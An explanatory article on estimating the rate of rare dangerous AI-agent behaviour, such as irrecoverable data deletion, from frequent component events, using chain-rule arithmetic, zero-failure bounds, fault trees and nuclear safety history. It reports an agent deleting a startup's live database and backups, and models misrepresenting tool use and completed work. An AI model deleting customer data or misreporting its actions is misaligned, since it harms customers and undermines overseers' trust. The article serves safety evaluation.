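# Estimating the rate of rare dangerous AI behaviour from frequent component events

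## The problem and the probability it requires

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to read files, run commands and call outside services until it finishes a task or gives up. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from first instruction to last action. Before releasing an agent, developers usually try it on a sample of tasks and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. This works well for common failures. But some serious harms are so rare that a test of practical size will probably contain none of them, even though users of the released agent start enough runs to produce them every week. One way to estimate the rate of such a harm is to measure the more frequent events that lead up to it and calculate its rate from theirs.

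The loss of a customer's data is a harm of this kind. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. The same call to the cloud provider's interface also deleted the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The provider's interface did not require confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the access tokens' permissions extended from one environment to another.

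Suppose that an agent irrecoverably deletes a customer's data about once in a million runs. This deletion is the end-to-end failure, the complete harmful outcome whose rate someone wants to know. A lab that makes 10,000 test runs would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI used 120,000 recorded agent runs to simulate an internal release of a coding agent. A test of that size would have only an 11% chance of seeing the deletion. By the end of September 2026, however, OpenAI's agent products ChatGPT Work and Codex had more than 35 million weekly users, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). If each of those users started one run a week, the assumed rate would mean about 35 deletions a week.

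Language models in general also process far more queries in deployment than in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compare evaluations, which use hundreds to thousands of queries, with deployed models, which process billions a day. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent after release.

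### Rates per step, per run and per deployment

A rate of "one in a million" needs a unit, such as a run or a step. A step is a single action within a run, such as one command or one edit. If a run takes 100 steps and each carries the same small risk, one deletion per million runs is one per 100 million steps. A deployment is all the runs that a stated group of users makes over a stated period, and its expected number of failures is the rate per run, $p$, times the number of runs, $n$. In July 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) put the number of weekly users of the same products at 10 million. If each user made one run a week, the expected number of deletions would have risen from 10 a week to 35 by September, even with no change in the agent.

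The probability that a deployment has at least one failure follows from the probability that it has none. One run passes without failure with probability $1-p$. If the runs are independent of one another, $n$ of them all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one failure in } n \text{ runs}) = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

The probability of at least one harmful output in $n$ queries is very nearly $np$ while $np$ is below about 0.1, but falls further below $np$ as $np$ grows. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and approximate this probability by $np = 1$. But $np$ is the expected number of harmful outputs per day. The probability of at least one is 63%, because about 37% of days would have none and others would have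 two or more.

Published rates come in several units, and it is easy to use a number from one in another without converting it. OpenAI says that its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and an agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that work, reports calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents the action as a search. It occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 in ChatGPT traffic, and the graders labelled only the final response of each conversation. If every response carried the same independent risk, someone who receives 50 responses would encounter it at least once with probability $1-(1-0.000352)^{50}$, or about 1.7%. That assumption is doubtful, since a person who asks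 for a lot of arithmetic presumably encounters calculator hacking far more often than one who asks for poems.

### The chain rule

Suppose that the deletion requires three things to happen in the same run:

- A: the agent obtains permissions that reach live customer data.
- B: the agent issues a command to delete that data.
- C: when the run ends, no usable backup exists.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use nearly the same case, an agent that gains elevated permissions and issues a destructive delete command. Each of A, B and C is a component event, a more frequent event that forms part of the path to the end-to-end failure. The chain rule of probability connects them:

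$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\; P(B \text{ given } A)\; P(C \text{ given } A \text{ and } B).$$

The second and third factors are conditional probabilities, meaning that each is the probability of an event given that the earlier ones have happened. Counting shows why the rule works. Suppose that 10,000 of a million runs contain A, 100 of those also contain B, and one of those 100 also contains C. The factors are then 10,000/1,000,000, 100/10,000 and 1/100. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the product is one in a million, which is the share of runs that contain all three events. The rule does not depend on anything about the agent and holds for any events, as long as the earlier ones can occur together.

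Its last factor is the awkward one to measure. Someone who wants to know how often backups are missing after an agent with wide permissions has issued a delete command needs a supply of runs in which exactly that has happened, and with the numbers above 10,000 test runs would yield one. The plain rate $P(C)$, the share of all runs that end without a usable backup, is far easier to obtain. It is tempting to write

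$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\,P(B)\,P(C),$$

but the replacement requires independence, the property that one event's occurrence leaves the other's probability unchanged. B must be as likely after A as it is in general, and C as likely after A and B together.

Checking the events two at a time is not enough to establish the second condition. When two fair coins are tossed, the events "the first lands heads", "the second lands heads" and "the coins match" are independent in every pair. Yet all three occur together a quarter of the time, while the product of their plain rates is an eighth. At PocketOS the dependence was much more obvious. The backups shared a volume with the live data, so once the delete command had gone through, their loss was close to certain, however rarely companies lose their backups in general.

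### What multiplication would save

People accept the risk of assuming independence because it greatly reduces the number of runs they need. If A, B and C each occur in 1% of runs and are independent, all three occur together in $0.01^3$ of runs, or one in a million.

The precision of a rate estimated by counting depends mainly on how many occurrences the count contains. For an event of probability $p$ in $n$ independent trials, the relative standard error (the typical size of the chance error, as a fraction of the rate itself) is

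$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} .$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the expected count is 100 and the relative error is about 10%. When we multiply three such rates, each estimated separately, their relative errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, as long as they are small. The product therefore has a relative error of about $\sqrt{3} \times 10\%$, or 17%. The three estimates take 30,000 trials in total, and some of these can take much less work than a full run. For example, checking whether a company's backups can be restored doesn't require an agent.

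Counting deletions directly, to the same 10% precision as each component, would require about 100 observed failures and therefore 100 million runs. Even the looser 17% precision would require some 34 million runs, roughly 1,100 times the number of trials the components took. At one trial a minute, a single machine would finish the component trials in three weeks and the 34 million runs in about 64 years.

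The component method's advantage grows with the number of events. For $k$ independent events that each have a small probability $q$, direct counting needs about $1/(k^2 q^{\,k-1})$ times as many trials as the component method for equal precision. At $q = 1\%$, adding a fourth event raises this factor from about 1,100 to about 60,000.

The 17% accounts for sampling error but not for dependence between the events. If the events are dependent, all three could occur together in as many as 1% of runs, even with the same individual rates of 1%, measured just as carefully.

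### Failures that need every event, and failures that any event causes

Multiplying small rates is right only for a failure that needs all of its component events. Where any one of them is enough, the probability for three independent events is

$$1-(1-P(A))(1-P(B))(1-P(C)).$$

At 1% each, the probability of at least one event is 2.97%, almost 30,000 times the probability of all three. Independence also matters much less here, because however the events depend on each other, the probability must lie between 1%, the largest single rate, and 3%, the sum of the rates.

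Much of the familiar arithmetic about long agent tasks concerns failures of this second kind, where a task fails if any one step fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently. Its chance of completing a run without error falls below 50% at 69 steps. The paper uses this only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and the steps may depend on one another.

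Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, modelled agent performance on the same assumption, treating a task as a long series of equal subtasks that each carry the same independent risk of failure. In that model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord changed his view in 2026 and concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. The paper argues that a comparison across tasks cannot establish this either. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early, so the average risk across the remaining tasks falls even when the risk within each task stays constant. A single rate per step may therefore not describe any actual task.

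A failure that can happen at any step is therefore more likely in a longer run. Adding another condition that must hold for the deletion to happen cannot make the deletion more likely. Real failures often combine these two patterns, because several routes can lead to the same harm and each route requires several events.

### Chance in the output and variation in the inputs

A rate per run averages over two sources of variation. A language model chooses each next fragment of text at random, according to a set of probabilities, so the same input can lead to different outputs. The inputs also differ because users bring different tasks, files, permissions and backup arrangements.

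To isolate the randomness in a model's output, Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one fixed input produces the behaviour when the output is sampled. This probability can be small without being zero. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always produced the most likely next fragment of text. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Innocent rephrasings of a request could also change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

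Two imaginary agents illustrate why the sources need separating. The first has an elicitation probability of one in a million on every task. The second always deletes the data on one task in a million and never on the rest. In a deployment where every run is a new task, both delete data at the same rate per run. Repeating one ordinary task ten million times would expose the first agent but not the second. A customer whose nightly job is the task that triggers the second agent would lose data on the first night with that agent, but could expect to run the job for thousands of years before losing data with the first.

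When inputs carry different elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one failure takes the more general form that Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If all the $p_i$ are small, the probability of at least one event depends almost entirely on their sum. It is 63.2% for a million runs at one in a million each, and also for a thousand runs at one in a thousand each plus 999,000 with no risk. But the sum depends on which inputs the model receives. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of severe resource consumption, in which a model uses far more computation than a request warrants, for twelve models. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, so a rate of dangerous behaviour has to be given for a stated population of inputs.

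The same is true of every component event. The 1% rates for wide permissions and for delete commands are averages over tasks, and they do not show whether the same tasks account for both. Someone who has only these averages knows how often each part of the failure occurs, but not the conditional probabilities that the chain rule requires. The question is when the rates of frequent component events support a statistical claim about the end-to-end failure, and what else someone must measure when they do not.

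## What direct counting can establish

With direct counting, the tester only checks whether the data is gone at the end of each run. The count already reflects any dependence between the steps, so the tester does not need the conditional probabilities that the chain rule requires. The first step is therefore to work out whether the tester can do enough runs to count the end-to-end failure itself.

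### The bound after a test without failures

Most tests of a rare failure will find none. A test that finds none supports an upper bound on the failure rate. It does not show that the rate is zero, as Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who claimed series of operations without a death or complication.

The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance that $n$ independent runs all pass, $(1-p)^n$, is exactly 5%:

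$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. With 10,000 clean runs, a lab can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300.

| Claimed rate is below | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure | Time for the clean test, at one run a minute |
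|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 2 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 29,957,322 | about 47.4 million | 57 years |

Before starting, the tester has to choose the number of runs and how many failures to tolerate. A tester who plans to accept no failures, but adds more runs after seeing one, gives a bad system a second chance to pass.

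The 95% means that if the true rate is above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests will record no dangerous behaviour. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what was known beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

An agent that only just satisfies the claim will usually fail the test. If its true rate is half the claimed limit, it has a 22% chance of passing the clean test in the table, and at a tenth of the limit the chance is 74%. To have a 95% chance of passing, its true rate has to be about 58 times lower than the limit.

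*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a standard contrast dye for medical imaging that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye causes none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new dye's reaction rate. This is twelve times the old dye's rate, so the absence of reactions does not even show that the new dye is as safe as the old one.

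### Runs that are not independent

The bound holds for independent runs on tasks that represent real use. Agent tests often depart from this by running each task many times. Suppose that 10,000 clean runs consist of 100 tasks with 100 runs each. If runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, the test contains less information than 10,000 separate tasks would. A standard approximation from survey sampling gives the effective number of runs:

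$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. $\rho$ is 0 if all tasks carry the same risk and 1 if each task either always fails or never does. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 917 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to 0.33%. With $\rho = 1$, they are equivalent to 100, and the bound is about 3%.

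A clean test cannot reveal $\rho$, because runs that all end the same way have no variation to correlate. The two imaginary agents in the previous section would probably both pass, although $\rho = 0$ for the one with the same small risk on every task and $\rho = 1$ for the one that always deletes the data on a few tasks. Without other evidence about $\rho$, the cautious choice is to count distinct tasks instead of runs.

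Repeated prompts are harmless if they come from random sampling of the right population. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), 3% of the sampled public conversations consisted of a single message that only greeted the model. These greetings are independent draws like any others if they also make up 3% of real conversations. But if real users mostly bring harder tasks, the greetings inflate $n$ with runs in which little could go wrong.

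Runs can also share conditions unrelated to the task, such as a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or a tool version. Williams and colleagues found that the median week-to-week variation in misbehaviour rates within a single deployment of a model was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may account for some of the variation. A bound from a million runs in one week under one configuration therefore applies to that configuration, and may not hold a month later.

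Finally, a count includes only the failures that the check detects. If the check catches only a fraction $s$ of all failures, the upper bound becomes $3/(sn)$, so a check that misses half the deletions doubles the bound.

### The limits of testing for very low rates

Aircraft software engineers encountered this problem earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a control system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

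Testers could not establish that a program meets the required failure rate by repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement, either. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one experimental program's failure rates after successive repairs. According to the trend, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

They also explain why redundancy does not make the claim easier to establish. Suppose that three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million executions, and the system fails only when two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about three times in a trillion executions. But establishing independence requires showing that joint failures are as rare as this calculation predicts, which takes as much testing as establishing the original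 claim. For example, if two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, a century of testing would probably contain no joint failure.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A system that receives one input a month but can be tested on one every tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing. An agent's run is hard to speed up, but copies of an agent are much cheaper than copies of an aircraft's computers. Ten thousand copies in parallel, each completing one run a minute, would finish the 30 million runs in the last row of the table in about two days. At an assumed cost of one dollar per run, that is $30 million, so testing agents is more often limited by money than by time.

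Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests of conventional software feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether testers could trust the test setup and the check on each answer. For the deletion, a tester would have to trust that the simulated backups behave like a customer's real ones.

### What prior evidence can add

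*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), which the 2011 article looks back on, treats the problem in terms of belief. It considers an observer who initially treats all failure rates as equally likely. After $t_0$ hours without failure, this observer should give the system a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of surviving another $t$ hours, so the chance of lasting as long again is only 50%. By the same reasoning, an agent with 10,000 clean test runs has about a 0.1% chance of completing 10 million runs in deployment without a failure.

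Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that complete ignorance before a test is unrealistic, so they ask what an observer must already believe to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours without one. In one of their examples, the observer must already give it a 46% chance before the test, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior belief.

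The same thing happens with the contrast dye. Winkler and colleagues suppose that a doctor expects the new dye to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. With the prior they use to represent this belief, the 167 clean cases give a 95% upper bound of 0.11% instead of 1.8%. But that prior already gave about an 88% probability that the risk was below 0.11%. Priors that supposedly express no opinion don't solve the problem either, because the upper bound from the same 167 patients can be anywhere from 1.8% to almost zero, depending on which of these priors the analyst picks.

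Developers can use the record of earlier products as prior evidence. If ten models from the same development process all met a requirement, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, $(n+1)/(n+2)$, gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. That leaves an 8% chance of failure even if the new model is similar to the old ones. Developers have no accepted measure of that similarity, so they can easily overstate what their record proves.

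Another response is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate protections. A company could similarly keep backups that its agent cannot access. A weaker claim about the agent would then be enough, but the company would also need evidence that the backups work.

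### Counting on replayed conversations

Many runs are of little use if the test tasks differ from what users ask for. Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, takes its inputs from real use. Researchers select a recent conversation with an older model, keep everything up to one of the user's messages (the prefix), and have the unreleased model write the next response. Another model grades each new response for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of responses that show a given kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Researchers can later apply the same grading model to real traffic and compare the observed rate with the forecast.

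Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of three earlier models. They forecast rates for 20 categories, including hateful content, fabricated facts and lies about tool results. They registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved the simulation. They filed the forecasts they evaluated in April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes.

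OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the deployments, with tail errors roughly ten times larger. The GPT-5.4 rates listed in the paper give a similar median of 1.47. Nineteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of four. The exception was calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 responses. All nine forecasts that were off by more than a factor of 1.5 were too low, which is worrying for a safety estimate.

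A forecaster who assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did would have had a median error of 1.53, almost the same as the simulation's. Williams and colleagues tested the difference statistically and found no overall advantage for the simulation. But the simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Across three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes in disallowed content, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, correctly predicted seven.

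To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment, so the remaining differences from real traffic came mainly from the simulation rather than from a change in what users asked. These differences accounted for the worst errors. Without them, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Better engineering could therefore remove much of the error, at least for behaviours common enough to count.

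The paper does not state OpenAI's floor of 1 in 200,000 messages, but the figure matches the size of the smaller samples, in which a behaviour at that rate would appear once on average. If the behaviour never appears in a sample of that size, the sample only supports an upper bound of 1 in 67,000 on its rate.

Williams and colleagues give a threshold of about 2.9 per 100,000 for finding new kinds of misbehaviour in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. The rule of three would give 0.43 per 100,000. Their threshold is higher because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once.

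Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of its conversation prefixes and compared the rates in 19 categories with those in real use. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

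For six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the public data gave errors about 37 times larger than for the others. A few enormous misses presumably account for this, given how many forecasts were within a factor of 11. Old chat logs contain few of the long tasks with tools that someone would need to estimate the rate of an agent's deletions.

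### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's run is harder than replaying a chat, because an unreleased agent acting on live systems may cause the harm that the test is supposed to forecast. When Williams and colleagues simulated a coding agent's internal release, they therefore used a second language model to generate the tools' responses. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from the time of the run, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then tested whether a third model could distinguish the simulated ending of a run from the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them; random guessing would give 50%.

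OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

However, a plausible response from a simulated tool may differ from the real tool's. This matters for the deletion because whether a usable backup exists depends on the customer's systems. If the simulating model has no record of the backups, it has to make up an answer, and the measured rate of unrecoverable deletions will partly reflect which answers it tends to give. The replayed runs could still provide a good count of delete commands, whose frequency depends more on the agent.

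### When to count and when to use indirect methods

Littlewood and Strigini deny that there is one numerical limit to what testing can establish. Their advice is to ask, for each claim and level of confidence, whether the necessary testing is feasible. For a 95% claim that the rate is below $p^*$, count directly if the test can reproduce the whole failure and

$$s \, n_{\text{eff}} \, p^* \geq 3,$$

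where $s$ is again the fraction of failures that the check catches. This is the minimum for a clean test, and a lab that expects to see a failure or two should budget for more runs.

If the left side is well below 3, the lab needs either a weaker claim or an indirect method. For a claim of one deletion in a million runs, 10,000 independent runs with a perfect check make the left side 0.01, too small by a factor of 300. Splitting, importance sampling or a calculation from component events would have to make up that factor, and each requires assumptions that direct counting does not. The 10,000 runs are still worth making because they provide rates for the component events and can expose an indirect estimate that is much too low. If the estimate is one in a million and a deletion appears in those runs, either the estimate is wrong or an event with a 1% chance has occurred.

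## Breaking a failure into component events with a fault tree

To calculate a failure's rate from component events, an analyst must first decide which events to count and how they combine. Missile, aircraft and nuclear engineers do this with a fault tree, a diagram that shows how component events joined by AND and OR produce a failure. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for staff of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the procedure, in which the analyst starts with the failure and works backwards to its causes.

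### Stating the top event

The failure at the top of the tree is called the top event, and here it is the end-to-end failure. Vesely and colleagues warn that the analysis becomes unmanageable if the top event is too general and gives too narrow a view if it is too specific. "The agent harms a customer" is too general. For the deletion, a workable top event is "in one run, the agent deletes a customer's live data and no copy exists from which anyone can restore it".

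Which incidents count as failures depends on how the top event is worded. PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. Under the definition above, the incident was a near miss. It would be a failure if the top event were "a customer loses access to its data for more than a day".

The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, a telephone bell that is too quiet concerns only the instrument, while static on the line may come from far outside the house. For the deletion, the system should include the cloud provider's interface and the backups, since both affected the outcome at PocketOS. The analyst also has to set a time limit, because if the tester stops watching at the agent's last action, a deletion that the agent has scheduled for the following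 week will not count.

Vesely and colleagues advise analysts who want a probability to stop dividing events once they reach ones they can get data for. Dividing "the agent issues a destructive command" into "the agent misreads the task" and "the agent chooses the wrong target" helps only if someone can count how often each occurs.

### Gates and minimal cut sets

The analyst next writes down the immediate causes of the top event and joins them with a gate. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. The deletion needs an AND gate with three inputs, to which we can give illustrative rates:

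- The agent issues a command that would delete live data (1 in 1,000 runs).
- The permission check fails to stop the command (1 in 100).
- No usable backup exists (1 in 100).

Each input may have causes of its own. For example, a backup is unusable if the last backup job failed (say, 0.6% of cases) or if the backup exists but will not restore (another 0.4%). These two causes go under an OR gate. The analyst keeps breaking events down until every branch ends in an event with a measurable rate, or in one marked as undeveloped because it matters little or nobody has the information to go further.

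A cut set is a set of events that together are enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave a set that is no longer enough (PTC, *Fussell-Vesely Importance*). The deletion tree has two minimal cut sets. Both contain the destructive command and the failed check. One also contains the failed backup job, and the other contains the backup that will not restore. According to *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026), fault trees reveal what can go wrong especially through their minimal cut sets. Minimal cut sets are useful even without rates, because one with only a single event shows that the system has no second line of defence.

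If the events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its events' probabilities. Adding up the minimal cut sets $C_1, C_2, \dots$ gives a close approximation for the whole tree when the rates are small:

$$P(\text{top event}) \approx \sum_j \prod_{i \in C_j} p_i .$$

Here the sum is $0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.006$ plus $0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.004$, or one deletion in 10 million runs. The sum overstates the probability, here by about a quarter of one percent, because both backup faults could be present at once.

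Each rate also needs an uncertainty range. Suppose a tester saw 10 destructive commands in 10,000 runs, 100 failures in 10,000 trials of the permission check, and 10 failures in 1,000 attempts to restore a backup. The relative standard errors are about 32%, 10% and 32%, which combine to 46%. Calculated on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range extends about a factor of 2.5 either way, from one deletion in 25 million runs to one in 4 million.

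For larger trees, analysts usually have a computer draw a value for each rate from its range, calculate the top event's probability, and repeat this thousands of times. This method is called simple Monte Carlo sampling. Latin hypercube sampling divides each range into equally probable slices and draws from every slice, so it needs fewer repetitions to cover the extremes. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1992) described both methods.

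### Failures with a shared cause

The one-in-10-million figure depends on the check and the backup failing independently, but one set of credentials could defeat both. The agent at PocketOS used a root token, a credential with very broad rights, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

The simplest correction is the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failures into those with a cause of their own and a fraction, $\beta$, with a cause that makes every component in the group fail. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* describes a basic version that counts only the shared failures. If we keep the independent ones too, two components that each fail with probability $q$ both fail with probability

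$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2 .$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10\%$, this is $0.001 + 0.000081$, or about 0.00108, instead of 0.0001. Multiplying by the rate of destructive commands gives about 1.1 deletions per million runs, about eleven times the earlier estimate.

| Share of failures with a common cause ($\beta$) | Check and backup both fail | Rate of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10 million runs |
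| 1% | 0.0002 | 1 in 5 million |
| 10% | 0.00108 | 1 in 925,000 |
| 30% | 0.00305 | 1 in 328,000 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |

In the tree, the exposed credentials become a separate event under both the check and the backup. This creates a new minimal cut set with only two members, the destructive command and the exposed credentials. At $\beta = 10\%$, this cut set accounts for 93% of the deletions. A second backup under the same credentials would hardly help, since the new cut set would still produce one deletion per million runs. Giving the backups separate credentials would remove this cut set.

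To estimate $\beta$, someone has to record when the two components fail separately and when they fail together. Suppose a log contains 19 incidents: nine in which only the check failed, nine in which only the backup failed, and one in which both did. The check failed ten times, and the backup also failed in one of those incidents, so $\beta$ is 10%, even though only one incident in 19 was a double failure. A tester can also send destructive commands to copies of customers' systems and then try to restore the data. In 10,000 such trials, the tester would expect about 11 double failures if $\beta$ were 10% and only one if the failures were independent.

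The model does not fit cases like PocketOS, where the deletion itself destroyed the backups. If 5% of customers keep their backups on the same volume as their live data, at least 5% of successful deletions will leave no backup, even if ordinary restore tests fail only 1% of the time. The tree should use the backup failure rate measured after a deletion.

A language model acting as the permission check may also fail together with the agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed output as a valid premise for its own work, whereas a human colleague might question a dubious result. A checking model that reads the agent's explanation of a command could therefore approve the command because of the same mistake that led the agent to issue it.

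### What nuclear engineers learned

Reactor engineers wanted a number like this long before they could calculate one. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an American reactor safety committee said in 1950 that proof that the chance of disaster was one in a million would settle its concerns. General Electric, the contractor, had too little operating experience to provide that proof.

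The first large attempt was the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT three years and $3 million. To calculate the probability that a reactor's core would melt, the team combined fault trees with event trees, which start from an initial fault and branch forwards according to whether each safety system works. The study devoted much of an appendix to failures with a common cause, but its method of quantifying them drew the most criticism.

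The control rods, which shut down a reactor, are the best-known example. The team estimated that a single rod fails with a chance of 1 in 10,000, and wanted to know the chance that three neighbouring rods all fail. If the rods fail independently, that chance is one in a trillion. If all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does, the chance is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two and reported one in a billion.

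Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two numbers would have been 500 times the published probability, and the more pessimistic assumption alone would have given a probability 1,000 times the published one. That assumption is in effect a beta-factor model with $\beta = 1\%$, and the team claimed some experimental support for the 1%. Lewis and colleagues would have preferred upper and lower bounds to a single number, provided the bounds were narrow enough to be useful.

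They also cited a direct count. In 659 reactor-years, inspectors had found one shutdown system that would not have worked. If such a fault lasts two weeks before a monthly test reveals it, the system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times operators needed it, which is four to five times the study's estimate. But one failure is weak evidence, because even if the study had been right, there was about a 20% chance of at least one such failure in that time.

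In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because their cables were not properly separated. The study appeared seven months later and still did not treat fire as an important cause of accidents. An appendix did analyse the fire, including the failure of four pressure-relief valves after five and a half hours. The team treated the time of failure as random, with an average of five and a half hours, and calculated a 63% chance of the valves failing sooner, when the danger was greater. The valves had actually stopped working because frequent use had emptied the tank of compressed air they shared.

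Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's overall probability was too high or too low. They thought it dealt inadequately with common causes, but also gave operators too little credit for improvising, as they had at Browns Ferry. They were certain that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more favourable. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concludes that the study was probably too pessimistic, and that if it was too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

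Lewis and colleagues nevertheless judged the method sound, although one member doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than experience had already established. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) disowned the study's executive summary. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred in the accident. Fault trees returned to favour largely because the study had identified these weaknesses, regardless of how accurate its final number was.

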